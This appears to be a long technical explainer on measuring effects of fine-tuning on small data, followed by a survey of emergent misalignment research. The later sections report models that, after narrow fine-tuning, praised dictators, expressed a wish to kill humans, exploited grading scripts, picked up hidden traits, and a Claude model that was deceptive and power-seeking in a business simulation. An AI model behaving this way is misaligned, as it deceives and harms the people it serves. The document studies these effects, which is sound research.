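A model's final score can be misleading about how much it learned if its starting score is unknown. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned models to predict the choices people made in psychology experiments. Training lowered the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 0.203, from 0.731 to 0.528, and that of a 14-billion-parameter one by 0.138, from 0.647 to 0.509. The final losses alone would suggest that the larger model learned more.

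Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) give a good example of how to set up the copy trained on seeds alone in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*. They started with 10 or 20 labelled texts from each of five datasets, added ten texts for every original, and fine-tuned BERT 15 times per setting. One version added only exact duplicates of the originals, and another added real texts not used elsewhere in the study. The scores are averages of accuracy for two-class tasks and macro F1 for the others.

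| Added to the originals | 10 originals | 20 originals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Paraphrases by T5 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| Paraphrases by ChatGPT | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New examples by ChatGPT, which saw three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real texts | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Paraphrasing looks useless when compared with the row for copies, while the new examples clearly help. Without that row, someone could credit the T5 paraphrases with a gain of 0.6 points at 20 originals.

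Piedboeuf and Langlais also found that earlier studies had trained their unaugmented models badly. On a dataset of spoken commands, careful tuning raised the unaugmented model's score from a published 48.6 to 66.8. They had hundreds of labelled texts for that tuning, which the utility doesn't have, but it can at least try the same learning rates for the seeds-only copy as for the main model.

To make neutral rewrites, the utility could keep its 240 texts but train the copy on a different question, such as whether the complaint mentions a time of day. That keeps the generator, the length and the number of steps the same, and changes only what the model learns from the labels. Randomly assigning "urgent" and "routine" to the texts would not be neutral. The loss on random labels is lowest when the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so training pulls all log-odds towards zero. An urgent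 complaint that began at −2.9 would rise by up to 2.9, although the model had learned nothing about urgency. The gap between urgent and routine complaints would shrink, however, so measuring the gap would still distinguish this effect from learning about urgency.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of random labels is a random reward. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve atmospheric science problems. When they rewarded correct answers, its scores on four groups of new problems rose by between 19 and 24 points. When a coin flip decided each reward, its scores on the same problems changed by between −3.9 and +3.0 points, so rewarding correct answers must have caused most of the gain.

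Another option is to compare the model with a copy trained on the opposite answers, but this exaggerates the effect. Milano and Marocco trained one model to choose the depressed or paranoid reaction to everyday situations and another, in the same format, to choose the healthy one. They then measured the distance between the two models' predictions, which includes both models' changes from the original. If one training run raises the log-odds by 1.5 and the opposite run lowers them by 1.5, the measured difference is 3.0.

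### Why all rewrites of a seed must stay together

A random sample of the rewrites is as unreliable for the final test as it is for deciding when to stop training. Suppose the 24 training seeds had random labels, so there was no rule to learn. If a random fifth of the 240 rewrites formed the test set, a model that copies the label of the most similar training text would score close to 100%, because that text would nearly always be another rewrite of the same seed. If the rewrites of each seed were either all in the training set or all in the test set, the same model would score about 50%. A model can therefore do well on the random split just by recognising seeds, so the split by seed is needed to measure whether it can classify a new complaint.

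This kind of leakage can be hard to notice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems generated from 250 templates, and needed separate parts of the data to make predictions and to check them. The first version of the analysis put different templates in each part, but all 250 came from the same 100 original questions at three levels of difficulty, so 28 to 37 questions appeared in both parts. Splitting by original question barely changed the results for ordinary accuracy. On a second measure, whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the original split had made a correction look better than it was. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 80% of the time with the original split and 76% with the new one. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new split also left fewer questions for making the predictions.

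The utility should therefore split its texts by the broadest origin they share. If five customers wrote about the same burst pipe, all five complaints should be used for training or all five held back. The generator's prompts must not include a held-back complaint either, even as an example for a different seed.

The main test should use the held-back complaints as customers wrote them. The same generator produces the rewrites and the training texts, so a model may do better on rewrites just because it has learned that generator's style. A rewrite may also no longer fit its original label. Rewrites of the held-back complaints are still useful for testing whether a change of style changes the model's label, but the utility should report those results separately.

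### How much information 200 test rewrites contain

If the utility writes ten rewrites of each held-back complaint, it has 200 test texts, but they contain much less information than 200 separate complaints. A model that misses one version of a complaint will probably miss the others too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two rewrites of the same seed, *n* the number of seeds and *m* the number of rewrites per seed. If each result has variance σ², the variance of the average is

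σ²/(*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by it gives the effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With 20 seeds, ten rewrites each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200/5.5, or about 36. More rewrites hardly help, because it can never exceed *n*/ρ, which here is 40. The utility could reach 40 by labelling another 20 real complaints.

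Qiu found that ρ was 0.74 when a small maths model answered problems from the same template, which differed only in details such as the numbers. The score on 100 test problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically about 0.03. Close paraphrases of a complaint are probably more like the maths problems, and new examples inspired by it may fall between the maths problems and the programming tasks.

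The utility can estimate ρ from the six training runs it used to choose the number of passes. Together they provide results on 24 left-out seeds with ten rewrites each. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for such an estimate.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *p* on *N* texts is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). It works badly on small tests. If the model gets 19 of 20 complaints right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has no width, even though the model could still make mistakes on other complaints.

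The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*N*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%.

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. When the texts are rewrites, one can use the effective sample size for *N*. This is approximate, but much better than treating the rewrites as independent. The table assumes an accuracy of 80% on 200 rewrites of 20 complaints.

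| Correlation ρ between rewrites | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 64% to 90% |
| 0.74 | 26 | 61% to 91% |
| 1 | 20 | 58% to 92% |

The last row also applies when the model gets 16 of the 20 original complaints right. To measure the model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, the utility would need around 250 separate complaints.

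Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the questions, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval did well, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After 16 correct answers out of 20, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(17, 5) distribution, which is again 58% to 92%.

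For questions that come in groups, as rewrites do, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every size. However, Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data from the same assumptions that the Bayesian intervals use, which favors those intervals. When they changed the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

Qiu used real results to test a correction close to the one in the table, multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. With ρ estimated from separate data, this raised coverage for ordinary accuracy on the maths problems to 93–98% when there were several problems per template. Intervals made by resampling whole templates from the test set itself had only 85% coverage when there were 10 templates, because that is too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

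### Comparing two models on the same complaints

Suppose the prompt baseline gets 14 of the 20 complaints right and the fine-tuned model gets 17. Their separate intervals overlap a good deal, but comparing them ignores that both models classified the same complaints. Only the complaints that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better.

McNemar's test uses just these. Let *b* be the number of complaints that only the fine-tuned model gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. If the models are equally good, each of the *b* + *c* complaints is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. If training fixed five complaints and broke two, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

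2 × (21 + 7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.45,

where 21, 7 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get five, six and seven heads from seven coins. If it fixed three and broke none, the chance is 0.25. With five fixed and none broken it is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03. On 20 complaints, then, an improvement of less than 30 points can't reach the conventional 5% level.

Comparing log-odds on the same 20 complaints is often more sensitive. For each complaint, the utility subtracts the baseline's log-odds from the fine-tuned model's, then reverses the sign for routine complaints so that a positive difference always means improvement. Suppose the 20 differences have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√20 = 0.34, and the 95% interval is 0.10 to 1.50, using 2.09 instead of 1.96 because the sample is small. Fine-tuning has then probably moved the log-odds in the right direction on average,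 even if only three labels changed. For rewrites, the utility should average the differences within each seed and calculate the interval from the 20 averages, so that each seed counts once.

Pairing narrows the interval only if the paired results tend to rise and fall together. Results on the same complaint usually do, since some complaints are harder than others for any model, but paired training runs may not. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts, using the same 15 random starting points for both. The correlation between the paired runs was −0.36, so pairing made the interval wider.

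### Repeating the seeds, the rewrites and the training

All these intervals describe one trained model. They account for chance in which complaints ended up in the test, but not for how the results might differ if the utility trained again. A new run starts from different random LoRA weights and uses the texts in a different order. Programmers control both with a number called the random seed, which is unrelated to the seed texts.

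*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds and found that the results varied by about twice the usually reported error bar. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. That was the most extreme case, and part of the difference came from randomness in the model's answers. Reading the label probabilities would remove that randomness.

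Fixing the random seed doesn't stop scores from varying between runs. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that scores varied as much across three training runs with the same seed as across six with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points). This happens because the hardware adds numbers in a slightly different order each time unless it is configured not to. Estimates of this variation can also be misleading when they come from only a few runs. In *AQLoRA*, the ratio between two methods' variances was 71 after three runs each and 1.2 after six.

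For the utility, three things can vary:

| Source of variation | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of seeds | The labelled complaints used as seeds | The generator's prompt and the training settings |
| Generation | The 240 rewrites | The 24 seeds and the training settings |
| Training run | The random seed | All the training texts |

Repeating the whole procedure with new seeds and new rewrites gives a more precise estimate of the method's average accuracy than repeating only the training, though it takes more work. Suppose the choice of seeds causes a standard deviation of 6 points in accuracy, and generation and training cause 3 points each. The average of five training runs on one set of rewrites has a variance of 36 + 9 + 9/5 = 46.8, or a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run uses new seeds and new rewrites, the variance is (36 + 9 + 9)/5 = 10.8, or a standard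 deviation of 3.3 points, which is about twice as precise for the same number of training runs. Repeating only the training would also make the method look more consistent than it is, because the five results would differ by only about 3 points.

The utility has only 44 labelled complaints, so it can't collect five independent sets of seeds. It could instead repeatedly split the 44 at random into 24 seeds and 20 test complaints, and generate and train from scratch each time. Any two sets of seeds would share about 13 complaints on average, so the results would vary less than they would with new complaints. The utility would have to settle every choice before the first split, because each complaint will sometimes be in the test. The average result would describe the method, and the model the utility finally uses could do better or worse than that average.

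These sources can also affect one another. The order of the training texts might matter with one set of seeds and not with another, so an experiment that fixes the seeds could blame the order for too much or too little. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, propose a way round this. They vary one factor while keeping the others fixed, record the standard deviation of the results, and repeat this for many settings of the others. If *s*₁ is the average of these standard deviations, *s*₂ the standard deviation between the averages for the different settings, and *s* the standard deviation when everything varies, the importance of the factor is

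(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*s*.

A positive value means the factor matters more than all the others together. For fine-tuning, Pecher and colleagues combined 10 settings of the factor with 100 of the rest, which took 1,000 runs, plus another 1,000 to estimate *s*. They report that results were already stable with 10 settings of the factor and 20 of the rest. That would still take 400 runs for one factor, or about 13 hours at two minutes each. With this method, they also found that models which learn from examples in a prompt aren't always sensitive to the order of the examples, although earlier studies had claimed they were. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) lists further factors that researchers have varied, including the software and the augmentation itself.

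The utility should publish each run's result as well as the average, however many runs there are. A lower average can come from a method that is usually worse or from one that occasionally fails. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in three comparisons, and between 76% and 95% of the gap remained after the researchers dropped the best fifth and worst fifth of the runs. The typical LoRA run was therefore also worse, which the averages alone could not have shown.

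### Varying the number of seeds

If more seeds change the model's labels more, that is better evidence of cause and effect than a single comparison. A dose-response design tests this by training on several amounts of data. The utility could put its 12 seeds per class in random order and use the first 1, 3, 6 and 12 of each class, for totals of 2, 6, 12 and 24 seeds. These sets are nested (each contains all the smaller ones), so a change in the result from one size to the next must come from the added seeds or from random variation between training runs, not from the loss of a useful seed.

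The utility has to decide what else stays fixed, because that determines which question it answers:

| Question | Vary | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Do more seeds help? | 2, 6, 12 or 24 seeds | 240 rewrites in total and the number of training steps |
| Do more rewrites help? | 0, 2, 5 or 10 rewrites per seed | 24 seeds and the number of training steps |

A copy trained on neutral rewrites for as many steps serves as the zero dose.

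Oh and Gobet trained models on nested sets of a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of their data, with every set covering all 160 experiments. For the 14-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the data lowered the loss by less than the one before (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008). But every model made one pass through its data, so models trained on larger sets also took more training steps, which may explain part of each gain.

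One ordering of the seed texts and one training run per size aren't enough to establish a trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on four training sets of up to 2,600 examples. With one random seed, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the set grew, and the 95% interval for the change between 2,000 and 2,348 examples excluded zero. The researchers then used nested sets, where each larger set contained the smaller ones, and trained again with three other random seeds. The trend disappeared, with an average error of 0.040 or 0.041 at every size. The original interval had accounted for uncertainty from the test items but not for variation between training runs.

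The order of the seeds matters for a similar reason. If the only complaint about gas is the seventh urgent seed, the step from 12 to 24 seeds will look especially valuable. With five random orders, the utility can calculate for each one how much the gap in log-odds between urgent and routine complaints grows each time the number of seeds doubles. If these five slopes are 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, their mean is 0.4 and the 95% interval is 0.20 to 0.60. Each slope uses all the sizes at once, so this method can detect a trend that no single step would reveal. However, all five orders end with the same 24 seeds, so the interval is too narrow for predicting what a different 24 would do.

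### A 50-point difference that could be zero

A careful experiment by Ran and colleagues shows that even a very large effect can remain uncertain when there are few independent units. They tested whether a few worked examples help a model learn formulas that reinforcement learning alone doesn't teach it. The task was solving physics problems, not classifying texts, but the utility might run the same kind of dose-response experiment.

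In one experiment, researchers chose 17 physical mechanisms, such as the effect of CO₂ on radiation, that Qwen3-8B could rarely calculate correctly. They randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples for a short round of fine-tuning, then used the same reinforcement learning for all mechanisms. They ran the whole experiment twice with different random seeds, which produced 34 results. Accuracy was 61.3 points higher with examples than without (95% interval 38.5 to 82.9). The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without.

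They then repeated the experiment with another model, Ministral 3 8B, on 12 mechanisms. They had written down before the runs that the replication would succeed only if the difference was at least 30 points and its interval was entirely above zero. The difference was 50.0 points, but the interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4, so the replication failed.

| Worked examples | Results | Mechanism learned |
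|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

The six results without examples, which form the control group, came from only three mechanisms, each trained twice. The model learned one of them both times, which alone raised the control average from zero to about 33%. The interval comes from resampling whole mechanisms, drawing three at random with repeats allowed. The learned mechanism is missing from 30% of such draws and appears at least twice in 26%, so the control average is 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% depending on the draw, and the difference changes with it.

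Increasing the control group from three of the 12 mechanisms to six would have narrowed the interval by only about 13%, if results vary equally in both groups. The main problem was the small total number of mechanisms, which running each one more times would not have changed.

The control group also wasn't fully neutral, because all the models first trained on some of their own correct solutions to standard problems. This raised Ministral's success rate on the mechanism it learned without examples from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%, which Ran and colleagues think was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

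Different mechanisms received different numbers of examples. Successes fell from four in five with one example to four in six with two, possibly only because the second group of mechanisms was harder. Comparing the same mechanism with and without examples avoids this problem. In the first experiment, six mechanisms had examples with one random seed and none with the other. Four of them reached about 100% with examples and 0% without, and none showed the opposite.

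Ran and colleagues also pooled both experiments. In all 22 cases where a model succeeded in at least 2% of attempts after the examples, it went on to learn the mechanism. They chose the 2% threshold after seeing the results, so this is a hypothesis for the next experiment to test.

The replication's interval contains both zero and the 61.3 points measured in the first experiment, so it doesn't show that worked examples fail to help Ministral. If the utility got such a result, it should report that the effect may be large but that its data can't rule out no effect, and then label more complaints.

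## How narrow data changes behaviour outside the task

Fine-tuning on 240 complaints could change how the model answers questions that have nothing to do with complaints. One way is forgetting, which weakens old skills, but some narrow datasets have also given models new preferences, an old-fashioned manner or a readiness to do harm in conversations unrelated to the training texts.

### Insecure code

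Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, some of the models gave answers that praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) cites a model's answer to a question about wishes, which expressed a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

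How often the model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original work, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model answers ordinary questions.

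Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure examples for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it must depend on the apparent reason for writing the code and not only on the code's flaws.

This control has not always worked. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 14B and had another language model rate 400 answers from each version for alignment and coherence. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Each set of 400 answers came from the same eight questions, so the higher rates for the educational version may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the educational framing reduced misalignment in this model.

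Other harmful data had a larger effect. After training on about 230,000 tokens of harmful data from four domains, the model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on harmless data of the same size and variety. So most of the misalignment must have come from the harmful content rather than the amount of training.

A much smaller dataset can also change behaviour outside the task. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, 194 of which showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was graded. Those 194 had a system prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. The rest were ordinary answers with an ordinary prompt. With the grading prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time, up from about 7% before fine-tuning. The rate didn't rise with the ordinary prompt, so someone who tested only that prompt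 would have missed the change.

How much narrow data changes behaviour outside the task depends on how well the model learns the data, as well as on the number of examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several harmful datasets and found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that had learned the harmful data equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. A model can easily memorise a small dataset, so small size alone doesn't make the data safe.

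### Harmless data with wide effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in answers to unrelated questions. They reported a much weaker effect in open-weight models. All the answers in the training data were out of date in the same way, though nothing in the data was harmful or about history.

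The persona's strength also depends on the number of archaic examples. Clarke and colleagues, who found that adding current bird names strengthened the persona, made their 600 archaic examples by pairing each of the 208 names with several wordings of the request. Trained on their largest mixture, Gemma 3 4B used the persona in 77.3% of its answers to the user whose name marked the archaic examples. With only 100 archaic examples and the same total amount of data and training, the rate was 7.7%. Because 100 examples can contain at most 100 of the 208 names, it is unclear whether the rate fell because of less repetition or fewer different names.

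Training on good answers can also have side effects. Zhang and colleagues took questions from an online chemistry forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. People wrote all of the answers, so the effect can't have come from hidden traits of a model that generated the data.

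In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), training on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder music, also made models broadly misaligned, though nobody would remove such statements on safety grounds.

In each of these cases, the model learned to write answers that shared some feature. The utility's model learns only to answer "urgent" or "routine", so its answers have much less room to show a style or preference. But the labels still express a judgement, and a training set with gas leaks labelled "routine" might have something in common with a set of reckless advice.

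### Traits hidden in a generator's text

In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model through text that never mentions the trait. In a typical experiment, both start as copies of the same model. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves wolves, and the teacher continues thousands of number sequences. A program removes every answer that isn't just numbers in the right format. The researchers train the student on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and then ask it what its favourite animal is.

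*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested subliminal learning in Qwen2.5 7B with 10,000 sequences per trait. With LoRA at rank 32, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect vanished with full fine-tuning. The best rank depended on the animal. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

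The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% figure is for a student that had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. When tested without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. In further tests with cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA weights only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which recovered most of the effect. The student had learned to associate the preference with a word that appeared in every training example.

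The title of their paper is too strong, however, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. Pythia has versions pretrained from different random starting weights and with the data in different orders, so they could vary the two separately. For each combination, they trained students with many different settings and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

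| What differs between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing a base model makes the effect much larger, but some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. For that pair, 14% of the runs beat every control with a median gain of 2.5 points, where the gain is the rise in the probability of the favourite animal compared with the control.

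Much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone reading the training texts one at a time would miss a signal like this, because no single text contains it.

Such an experiment may resemble ordinary practice. If the utility prompts a model to write as a furious customer and then trains the same model on the results, the setup consists of a teacher with a system prompt and a student with the same base model. The risk is small with labelled complaints, because the loss covers only the labels, which come from people, but it is greater with synthetic documents, where the loss covers every word the generator wrote.

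Having the model write its own training documents may reduce forgetting, but it also creates the best conditions for subliminal learning. The utility can avoid most subliminal learning by using a generator from another model family. If it uses the same model, it should keep the generator's system prompt plain, because a model without special instructions has few traits to pass on that the student doesn't already have.

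Training on a teacher's probabilities, as in self-distillation, probably needs more care than training on its text. Tang and colleagues found that students needed fewer steps when they learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

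Narrow training data has also had side effects in a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on material that covered business skills and robustness against other AI systems working against it. The company later found that this material had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and left it out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

Opus 4.8 seems to have lost some useful skills along with the fault. Vending-Bench tests how much money a model can make running a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.7 but none in Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 still took part in some price-fixing. It also did much worse at the task. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model became more honest but weaker against prompt injections (instructions hidden in the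 material it reads) and in other adversarial situations, and thinks the missing training is the likely cause.

The two versions probably differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't show how much of the change this component caused. The case still differs from the insecure code in a way that matters for the utility, because the developer was trying to teach useful skills and nobody set out to build a flawed dataset.

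### A character that training brings out

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model infers from its training data what kind of person is writing. During pretraining it learned which traits go together in people, for example that an author who gives reckless advice on one subject is probably reckless on others. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model write as a careless or malicious character that it could already represent. This would also explain why the educational control did not produce the same misalignment, because a person who writes insecure code for a course has a good reason for it.

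Nadaf tested this by looking for such a character in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt, then processed it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference between the two sets of hidden states reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences for many responses and found the four directions that captured most of them. Directions from different domains, such as code and sports, overlapped far more than random ones would.

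The main experiment removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of *U* are the directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one, a hidden state *h* becomes

*h′* = *h* − *UUᵀh*.

Without the intervention, training on harmful data led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the directions removed, the rate was 0.0% on all 83 groups of test questions. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the directions to the hidden states of the original model, which then gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time while remaining coherent.

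These effects are large, but the intervention also prevented the model from learning the harmful task. On a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence to the trained behaviour was 0.902 without the intervention and 0.000 with it. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it isn't surprising that it gave none elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the directions connect a narrow habit to a broad character or are needed for any harmful answer. The random directions are also a weak control, because they probably carry much less of the information the model uses.

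Removing the directions after training, while the model was answering, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Evidently, either the finished model has other ways of producing harmful answers or this intervention is weaker than the one during training.

### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. They argue that a model that has learned to answer one kind of prompt harmfully will also answer similar-looking prompts harmfully, and will do so less for other prompts. If they are right, it should be possible to predict before training which prompts the model will answer harmfully.

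They tested this with 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which had possible harmful answers. For each prompt, they took the original model's hidden state in a middle layer and calculated its distance from the average hidden state *c* of the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*).

The researchers then fine-tuned models on harmful data and had another model score their answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of its answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

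The relationship looks stronger than it is for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the scores depend linearly on distance plus independent noise, averaging groups of *k* turns a correlation *r* into

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*k*).

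With *k* = 20, a correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts becomes −0.73. At −0.23, distance would explain only about 5% of the differences between prompts. It could still identify the broad regions where a model is likely to misbehave, but it would be little help in predicting how the model answers any particular question.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from changes in format. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as programming tasks, and turned the insecure code into requests for advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions with the same content. Similarity predicts this result, because questions like "What should I do about this?" resemble a request for advice much more than a half-finished function. If the model were instead inferring a character from the bad advice, the format should matter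 less.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, either through an instruction in the system prompt or through eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, harmful answers should occur on the same kinds of prompt in all three cases. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
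|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

On average, the fine-tuned models clearly differ from the others, but instructing Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning it.

The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because a prompt that resembles the training data might bring out the character more strongly than one that doesn't. Nadaf found that three models, each trained on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or sports), had changed in nearly the same direction, and took this as evidence of a single underlying character. But all three datasets consist of requests for advice, so part of the similarity may come from their shared format. When Li and colleagues compared a model trained on medical advice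 with one trained on insecure code, the two directions were almost unrelated (an average cosine similarity of −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Similarity to the training data also fits the milder changes after training on political conversations, which faded on questions further from the training topics. It explains less well why training on bird names affects answers to general questions, which have little in common with a request to name a bird. That effect is easier to explain if the model has taken on the character of someone from the 19th century.

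### Loss of earlier safety training

Before its safety training, a language model continues harmful text about as readily as harmless text. Giordani proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes this training, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5 Coder 32B: the pretrained model, the chat model built from it, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the chat model on insecure code. The pretrained and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat model gave it a much lower one. In the deeper layers, the misaligned model's hidden states had also moved back towards those of the pretrained model.

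This fits the explanation, but any further training might move a chat model in that direction. None of the three models was fine-tuned on harmless code, so it is unclear how much of the movement was due to the security flaws.

Another part of Giordani's evidence is less convincing than it seems. He calculated the gradients, which show how training would change the chat model's weights, for insecure code and for the educational version, and found that the two often pointed in opposite directions. But he first subtracted the mean from the gradients, which can create the opposition by itself if the mean covers both datasets. For example, average gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. Nadaf measured how the first training step on each dataset would affect the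 probabilities of misaligned answers, without this subtraction. Both datasets shifted the probabilities in the same direction, and the effect of insecure code was only about 7% larger.

If erosion were the main cause, a misaligned model should go wrong on the same questions as its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 1,414 general questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects. The average correlation between their scores was 0.30 on both sets, so one model's scores explained only about 9% of the variation in the other's. Even that may overstate the link, since some questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. In most comparisons, the two models' overall scores also differed significantly.

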